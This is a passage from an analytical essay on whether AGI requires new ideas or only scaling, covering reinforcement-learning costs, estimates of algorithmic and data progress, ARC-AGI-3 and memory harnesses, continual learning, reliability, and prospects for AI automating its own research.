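(s/2) · log f₂ = s · log f₁, and therefore f₂ = f₁²

What a developer can get from 100 times more test-time compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

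Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning cheaply because they had spent so little on it. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. Ord estimates that matching the improvement between successive GPT generations would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. He concludes that developers will have to rely on longer reasoning, which they pay for every time someone asks a question.

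*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post, used Ord's figures to argue that continuing the trend is physically impossible because the next millionfold step would need several years' worth of the world's electricity. This objection would be serious if the methods never became more efficient. The post also asked why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel scientific idea. Within a year, OpenAI's Astra had solved long-standing mathematical problems.

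The research group Epoch AI gave a better reply to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. It agreed that test-time compute is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already do. But it noted that the data on reinforcement learning are limited, that this training has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that better methods reduce this cost about threefold a year and cheaper hardware another 1.3-fold. At that pace, an answer that takes thirty times more computation would fall back to its original price in about two and a half years. The estimates come from a few benchmarks and a small set of open models, so the real figure could be quite different.

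Ord's exact ratio may be out of date, but his point about budgets does not depend on it. A developer can raise spending on reinforcement learning from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of the cost of pretraining only once.

### Growth of computing capacity

The supply of chips limits how much further developers can scale. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

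The record for the most powerful AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. This growth benefits those who rely on test-time compute.

At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, each hundredfold step in the worked example takes five years. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a step takes less than three years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that if this trend lasted until 2030, the largest runs could use about 3,000 times as much computation as today's. But if the largest runs grow fivefold a year while the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold, the share of that capacity needed for the largest run nearly doubles each year. Developers can postpone the limit by training for longer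 or using their chips more efficiently, but they can't double their share indefinitely.

### How much came from better methods

A scaling law describes what happens when the method stays the same. The methods changed as well, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two effects. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each weight and each token becomes more effective as the years pass:

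N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. If a newer model reaches the same error as an older one with less computation than the formula would otherwise require, the fit counts the difference as progress.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, though they warn that they never directly observed a gain that large. Computing budgets grew about a millionfold over the same years. They attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scale and 5 to 40 per cent to better methods.

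Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and design. Anson Ho, the study's first author, takes this problem seriously in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The study assumed that all laboratories were equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

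### A few large changes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold improvement, less than the 21.7-fold improvement predicted by multiplying the separate results.

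They then compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), at several sizes. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level.

The saving grows because the transformer's error falls more steeply. Suppose that the avoidable part of the error is k₁C^(−s₁) for the LSTM and k₂C^(−s₂) for the transformer. If the transformer needs only C/f to match what the LSTM achieves with C, then

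f(C) = (k₁/k₂)^(1/s₂) · C^((s₂ − s₁)/s₂)

When the exponents are equal, f is constant, but if the transformer's exponent is larger, f rises with budgets even without any new inventions. In statistics that compare models from different years, this rise then appears as continuing progress in methods.

Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. They attribute a further factor of 3.7 to Hoffmann's better balance between model size and amount of training text, and 2.6 to all the other changes they counted. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, and the first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger, and the difference might come from better data, many small changes, or errors in either estimate.

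The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the extrapolation covers at least a ten-thousandfold increase in computation. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent, but the figure of 352 could change a lot. Researchers have also spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than on tuning transformers.

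If the estimate is roughly right, the sufficiency reading describes the years from 2017 to 2023 fairly well, because most of the gains came from scaling up the transformer. It describes 2016 badly, because a developer who had declared the science finished then and kept enlarging LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more computation by 2023 for the same result. Computing budgets grew about fourfold a year, so that developer would have been about four years behind.

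The result also complicates the view that progress came from routine trial and error. Trial and error takes the least compute on small models, where the transformer's advantage was modest. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some useful ideas might even make small models worse. Developers could miss such ideas if they abandon whatever fails on a small model.

### Better data

Neither study separates the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that remains after accounting for computation, because much of it comes from better data.

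Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Amodei in February, tested this with a co-author in September 2026. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The older text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest came from the whole web, and its compilers used a trained program to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

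Selecting data in this way fits the routine reading almost exactly, because a team tries a filter, trains a model, and keeps the filter if the scores improve. But most of these collections are selected from the same stock of web pages, so there is a limit to how long filtering can keep improving. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which models generate and which might get around this limit.

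They also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them numerically stable. Experiments with small models can't measure this benefit.

Other recent estimates vary widely. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many tests but had too little data to check whether progress depends on scale.

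| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving in computation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, partly extrapolated | 2.1-fold | Sensitive to the LSTM's exponent |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
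| Epoch AI (Ho's personal guess) | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty. Patel and Han's covers only the noise in their own experiment, not the choice of recipes and data. The central figures also differ, partly because the studies counted different things. Ho's guess is the highest partly because it includes post-training, which has the least public data.

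### Were reasoning models a new idea?

When de Freitas declared in May 2022 that only scaling remained, nobody had released a reasoning model like o1. Such models are therefore a fair test of his claim, if we can decide whether they were a new idea.

One reason to call them new is that developers began to scale something different. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Amodei himself saying that "a new type of scaling" is sometimes added to training, with reinforcement learning on chains of thought as his example from 2024. A model that learns from whether its final answer is correct can find methods that its training text never demonstrated. The timing also supports this view. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* argues that growth in pretraining had stalled by late 2024, so the older kind of scaling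 was no longer producing gains. The stall may have been temporary, since Brockman was praising a new OpenAI pretraining run by spring 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as if developers had spent ten times more on pretraining. That is similar to the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to the transformer, although reasoning models cost more to use.

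The first argument for an extension is that reinforcement learning is decades old and was already on Amodei's 2017 list. OpenAI's charts also suggest that much of the improvement came from letting the model write more. According to Ord, training helped somewhat when the reasoning stayed the same length, but most of the gain came from making the reasoning about thirty times longer.

Researchers have also asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it choose better among things it could already do. They often give the model N attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success is

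Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before training, a model solves A in 50 per cent of attempts and B in 0.5 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from about 25 to 45 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

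Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. They also compared a 14-billion-weight model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. On one kind of puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. The 12.7 per cent figure is limited evidence of new abilities, because an approach missing from 16 answers might have appeared in the next hundred. In one example, the trained model switched to binary search, a textbook technique that repeatedly halves a list to find an entry. The untrained model had not used it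 on that question but did use it on another, so at least in that case, the model had learned when to apply a technique it already had. The training runs were short and the model was fairly small, so these results can't rule out that larger runs teach more.

Reasoning training also depended on scale. Epoch AI suggests that it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If a model never reaches a correct answer, there is nothing to reward. On this view, pretraining had to come first, and reasoning training built on the abilities it produced.

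The routine reading fits this history best. The ingredients were known, no outside field had to supply the answer, and DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months. The strict sufficiency reading fits less well, because trained reasoning was missing from the usual list of methods in 2022. Its defenders can reply that if the early gain matched the effect of ten times more pretraining, developers could have achieved it with about a year and a half of ordinary growth in computation, though nobody has tested this.

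## Tests of the abilities critics say are still missing

Critics of the claim that only engineering remains have named abilities they think current methods cannot supply, and their lists can serve as predictions. If the claim is right, AI systems should be gaining these abilities without any great discovery, but if something essential is missing, they should still lack at least some of them after several years of heavy spending.

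Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) compiled an early list of missing or uncertain abilities in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, based on research published up to January 2023. They found that most AI systems had no persistence between sessions, no long-term plans and no continual learning. They also considered it wide open whether deep learning could generalise well, build causal models of the world, or learn from a few examples as the brain does. But they expected many of their statements about AI's limits to be out of date "within one or two years".

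Sceptics now commonly name six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. In the strictest version of this view, language models have made no progress on any of them, and AGI will take as long as solving all six.

Anyone checking such a list has to distinguish solving a problem from working around it. Someone with a poor memory who keeps an excellent diary has worked around the problem. The diary may be all they need, but their memory is still poor.

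### What has fallen

In early 2025 the best model scored 8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is very large for less than two years. A sceptic can fairly reply that passing exams was never among the abilities critics said were missing, and that more training should be expected to raise scores on questions with fixed answers.

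The list of missing abilities included hierarchical planning, which breaks subtasks into still smaller ones. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hardly possible without some planning of this kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model handled a maze game with guards and moving patrols. The model wrote one program to find its way, added others for combat and for the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it saw.

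Planning is largely solved for work on a computer. Developers achieved this by training models to reason at length, rather than through hierarchical reinforcement learning. The models write their plans down as text or code. This approach was a new idea only in the modest sense that reasoning models were. Projects that last for months or involve a body are harder, and success at programming is weak evidence of how well models can plan them.

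### Why a model stops learning

Continual learning has proved harder to achieve. Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends, partly for practical reasons. Millions of people use the same set of weights, so if every conversation changed them, the developer would have to keep a separate version for each user or let each user's conversations alter everybody's model. An update might also weaken the model's safety training or teach it something false that a user had repeated on purpose, so the developer would need to keep retesting the model.

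The scientific reason is forgetting. A network that trains only on new material often loses what it learned before, even when it has room for both. A network with two weights is enough to show this. Let its output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), so any two weights that add up to 2 will do. Suppose training on task A ends with both weights at 1. Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 0), which requires w₁ = 3. The error on task B does not depend on w₂, so training on it changes only w₁, and the weights end at (3, 1). The network now gets task B right, but its output for task A is 4 instead of 2.

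The weights (3, −1) would have solved both tasks. Training did not find them because the update rule follows the slope of the new task's error, which contains no information about the old task. In a real model, training on new material changes billions of weights that older skills also depend on.

Mixing old examples into the new training, which is called replay, completely solves the small case. Developers can do something similar when they train a new version of a model. But replay requires training again on examples of everything the model should still be able to do. This is practical for an occasional release but takes far too much computation to do after every conversation.

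### Notes instead of learning

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the model's weights unchanged and keep the new experience in its context, but space there is limited. Someone who reads and writes 30,000 words a day uses about 40,000 tokens, so a context of a million tokens holds about 25 working days. Six months of the same work would need five million tokens.

An agent can also learn by writing down what seems important and rereading it later. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, with several memory systems. One keeps the entire conversation for as long as it fits in the context window. Another gives the model a notepad that it updates at every turn, and a third automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant for each new step. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the feedback agents receive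 in their ordinary work is enough for them to learn without changes to their weights.

Storing lessons as notes doesn't overwrite a model's weights, but the notes can interfere with one another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) considers a coding agent that learns a rule from programs that fail at boundary conditions, such as the last item in a list. If the agent keeps all its rules in one shared memory, this rule may later turn up in its instructions for a different kind of repair, such as putting items in order. Learning one task has then made the agent worse at another, which is another form of forgetting. This form is much easier to manage, since a person can read the notes and delete a bad one.

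Test-time training adjusts some of a model's weights while the model is in use, often a small added set so that the original weights stay intact. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares this with learning in context, and its findings favour developing the two together. For instance, reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses the experience it has retained. Robots also need to adapt during use, because an object may weigh less than expected. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method Wang developed with LeCun and others that lets a learned model of the environment respond to such surprises during planning.

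Current systems can therefore work around the lack of continual learning for days or weeks, but the problem remains open over longer periods. The common workarounds are mostly engineering, such as longer contexts, better notes and better retrieval. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript, unconfirmed by DeepSeek, in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that continual learning is central to its research. If the transcript is accurate, at least one leading developer agrees that the problem is still open. An agent that improved over months on the job, as Patel's video editor does, would settle the matter.

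### Games without rules

Researchers have good measurements of how well models learn something unfamiliar over shorter periods. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade games designed to measure this, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, without any explanation of either.

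The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the organisers compare the player's number of actions with a human baseline, and a player scores 100 per cent by completing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. To set the baseline, they tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed the level. They had at first used the second-best person's number. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, because in at least one level an early choice could put the best result out of reach. The median is a fairer target, though it leaves out everyone who gave up.

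People can solve all the games, but The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1 per cent when the test came out. An analysis of two models from the following weeks found that they often recognised what an action did but drew a false general rule from it. At other times they mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew from training, or finished a level without learning anything they could use on the next. These errors are good examples of what critics mean by poor generalisation.

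By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the question of whether the low scores were an important finding or an artifact that would vanish once models had better memories. Memory turned out to matter a lot. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) begins with the company's surprise that a model which had solved long-standing mathematical problems did so badly at simple puzzle games.

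The explanation was partly the harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with a summary, a technique called compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with a sixth of the output tokens, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

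ARC Prize has since tested models both with its own harness and with one that uses the developer's memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### Model or memory?

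Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that a widely shared comparison tested the two models under different harnesses. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that let it keep its memory, while Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the standard one. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent when it could keep its memory, 34 points above its best result with the standard harness.

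But the headline exaggerates. In OpenAI's July experiment, Sol had the same two memory features and scored only 38.3 per cent, even on public games, which were easier for it than the hidden ones. Most of the gap between that score and 99.9 per cent must come from the model. We can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI needed a new idea to train the model.

Independent researchers closed most of the gap without changing the models' weights. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test it against all observations so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games this way. That figure is somewhat inflated, because when the system scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran the game at a higher setting and kept the better result. Another entry on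 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 100 per cent on the public games using a growing conversation history and a similar tested program.

Marcus and other critics have long argued that AI needs explicit symbols and rules. These results partly support them, since the successful systems describe each game in symbols. ARC Prize found that Astra invented its own shorthand for recording objects and plans. But the models write these symbols when they are useful, as a programmer would, rather than having them built into the network.

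Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, rose more gradually. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The organisers run a contest in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the best score in the 2025 contest as 24 per cent. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25 per cent.

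*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an openly available language model write and test programs separately, and another step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder also shrank the model to fit the hardware, trained it further by reinforcement learning, and sped up its output. No single component explains the score. The system is a very good example of the routine reading, although it also benefited from the progress already made in the model it started from.

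The organisers do not call any of this AGI. Their games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Leech and colleagues quote the computer scientist Boaz Barak as saying that people in AI have tended to underestimate future scores on particular tests and overestimate what those scores would mean. Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, and suggests borrowing some from the study of babies and animals.

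Generalisation is close to solved for small, closed problems but not settled for open-ended ones. In their 2024 update, Leech and colleagues estimated that memorisation accounted for 20 to 60 per cent of performance on most tasks, based on how far scores fell on deliberately novel problems. Memorisation cannot explain success on hidden games or new mathematical proofs, but it may still explain much of everyday performance.

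### How much data people and models need

Models need far more data than people do to become competent. A person who heard and read 30,000 words every day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words, or roughly 290 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because people also learn from what they see, hear and touch, but no plausible correction to the word count would close the gap. Older game-playing systems had the same weakness. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II by first imitating 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each comes to more than 18 years of continuous play.

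Once trained, however, models can be more efficient than people on some tasks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra with its memory intact needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a frontier model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

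So there are two kinds of sample efficiency, and critics and defenders often mean different ones. If P is the data needed to build the learner, s the data needed for each new skill, and n the number of skills it goes on to acquire, the average cost of a skill is

P/n + s

For Astra in these games, s is small. P is enormous, but the developer pretrains the model only once. If P is 33 trillion tokens and users give the model 33 million new tasks, each task's share of the pretraining is a million tokens. A popular assistant can easily receive more than 33 million tasks. This supports Amodei's guess that the wastefulness of pretraining may not matter.

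The argument fails where the training data lacks the right material. There may never be trillions of tokens about a rare disease or a newly built factory. A model can then rely only on what carries over from other subjects, which is why generalisation and data efficiency are hard to separate.

Astra compares less favourably with humans on cost than on number of actions. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. The run used only hidden games, of which there are 110, so it cost at least $171 a game. The price will probably fall quickly, as it has for other tasks.

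A few researchers are trying to reduce P itself. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest ARC test. The model also trained on the examples that come with the test puzzles, but not on their answers. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached almost 36 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026.

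In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a system that uses no neural networks and instead searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's winning network, it scored 31.5 per cent in the contest. These scores are far below the best, and Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. But the results make it harder to argue that learning to solve such puzzles requires training on trillions of tokens.

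Building a learner from little data is still an open problem, which pretraining works around. Of the abilities critics say are missing, this is the one where a new idea would most change the economics of AI.

### Learning from video

Next-token predictions are easy to score because text comes in discrete units. Video has no equally convenient unit, since a single pixel means almost nothing. The number of possible next frames is also enormous, though most differences between them, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, don't matter. LeCun's research programme is largely an attempt to predict the parts of a video that do matter.

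The field has made less progress with video than with text. NYU CDS describes a study by Victor Li, Carlos Fernandez-Granda and others of whether AI models could follow a stroke patient's rehabilitation from video. Even sophisticated models can struggle to describe how a hand moves and what it touches, which a relative of the patient could do. One clinical task can't show how far behind video models are in general, but it does suggest that the problem is unsolved. The problem matters for building household robots, though not for building programming assistants.

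### Knowing when not to answer

Sutskever said in 2023 that if language models fell short of economic expectations, the most likely reason would be unreliability. Leech and colleagues likewise put the most advanced models far below the usual engineering standard for reliability.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact, which is one part of reliability. In November 2026 it found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October the rate was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

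A model with a low rate may know less than one with a high rate. Suppose one model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and answers wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest. It gives a false answer to about 18 per cent of all questions, so a fifth of its answers are wrong. Another model answers 50 per cent correctly and answers wrongly on 4 per cent of the rest. One in 26 of its answers is wrong, but it leaves almost half the questions unanswered. A pharmacist would want the second model, though a researcher looking for leads might prefer the first.

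Developers can influence this choice through how they score answers in training. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p gains from answering only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

If a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, a model improves its expected score by guessing whenever it is unsure. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores zero. The model should then answer only if it is at least 50 per cent sure when c is 1, or at least 90 per cent sure when c is 9. For this to work, the model needs a fairly accurate sense of how likely it is to be right.

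The spread from 4 to 59 per cent implies that current methods don't make frequent guessing unavoidable. All four models belong to the same broad family, and one developer has brought the rate very low. If a missing discovery were the cause, we would expect every leading model to do badly. Greater capability doesn't by itself eliminate guessing either. Gemini 4 Argon guesses least, but it scored about 20 points below GPT-6.2 Astra, which guesses most, on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness.

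Reliability over long tasks is harder. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. It therefore completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time if it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the time if it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time. Critics are right that each tenfold cut in the error rate can take a lot of resources.

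Agents can compensate for errors by checking their work. If an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right, and a test catches nine out of ten mistakes for it to fix, its effective success rate rises to 99.9 per cent per step. This is probably one reason agents have improved so much faster at programming than at other kinds of work, since software is easy to run and test. Checking helps much less with a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, where a mistake may not come to light for months, so reliability remains an open problem there.

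### When a workaround is enough

A defender of the completion claim can accept nearly all of this and reply that it doesn't matter how a system reaches a goal. An employer who wants working software has no reason to care whether the agent remembers last week's meeting in its weights or in a file. Under OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work, a workaround is as good as a solution if it does the job at an acceptable price.

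The reply is strong, and it also affects how to interpret the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The standard harness discards a model's reasoning between moves and keeps only its notes, a restriction no human tester faced. If the developer sells memory as part of the system, it seems fair to count it as such and treat the higher scores as the relevant ones.

ARC Prize defines AGI differently, as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Whether the workarounds satisfy this definition depends on whether pretraining counts as learning. Astra already meets the standard on these games if we ignore pretraining, but falls short by a factor of perhaps 100,000 if we include it. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard harness.

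Another difficulty with the diary is that a model with frozen weights gains only what it has written down and can find again. The memory that took Astra to 99.9 per cent helped it within a game, whereas a person who has played a hundred such games is likely to be better at the next one in ways that are hard to put into words. Written notes may capture nearly all the rules and facts a job requires, but very little of a video editor's taste. Nobody has yet measured how much of a skilled job can be written down, so the defender's reply is more secure for programming than for work in general.

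Faisal reports that the ARC organisers plan to release their next test, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 and are designing its tasks to require new ideas instead of the application of known ones.

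## Whether AI systems can do the remaining research themselves

If AGI still requires new ideas, AI systems may be able to find them instead of people. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help. He said he reached this view reluctantly because he was unsure that society was ready for this change.

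### Relativity or Lego

Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. Occasionally, he says, someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer or the mixture of experts, which lets DeepSeek's model use only a fraction of its weights for each token. Most of the time, researchers enlarge a system that works, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. Much of the rest is rerunning known experiments with different settings, and very little of either kind of work needs unusual insight.

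He then goes through public tests of this kind of work.

| Task | Early result | Result by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench) | 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% |
| Reproducing published results from their code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times |
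| Length of task that AI completes half the time | 30 seconds (2022) | 12 hours |

A person needs four to eight hours to make the training program in the fourth row run four times as fast. The models did worst at post-training other models, where they scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the versions made by human researchers.

Clark infers that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering. An AI that never had a radical idea could therefore still improve itself, though more slowly than one that did.

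The argument is weak where it infers how much an activity matters from how common it is. A machine that did all the routine work of 2016 perfectly, and nothing else, would have kept tuning LSTMs and would not have invented the transformer. Clark partly accepts this. He gives only a 30 per cent chance of success by the end of 2027 because he doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas. Together with his figure for the end of 2028, this implies that if 2027 passes without success, the chance for 2028 is 0.30/0.70, or about 43 per cent.

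He also says that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current paradigm has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to repair. Most supporters of the completion claim have not offered a test with a deadline like this one.

### Choosing the experiments

Clark's benchmarks mostly measure how well AI carries out a given task. Researchers also have to decide what to try next, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of that skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, may only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so that the Researcher can't score well just by being good at programming.

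The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist hostile prompts. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budget but without AI help in designing experiments. Their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

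The main measure is

m = (computation the expert needed to reach a score) / (computation the model needed to reach it)

The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If an expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model passed after 20 hours, m is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months afterwards.

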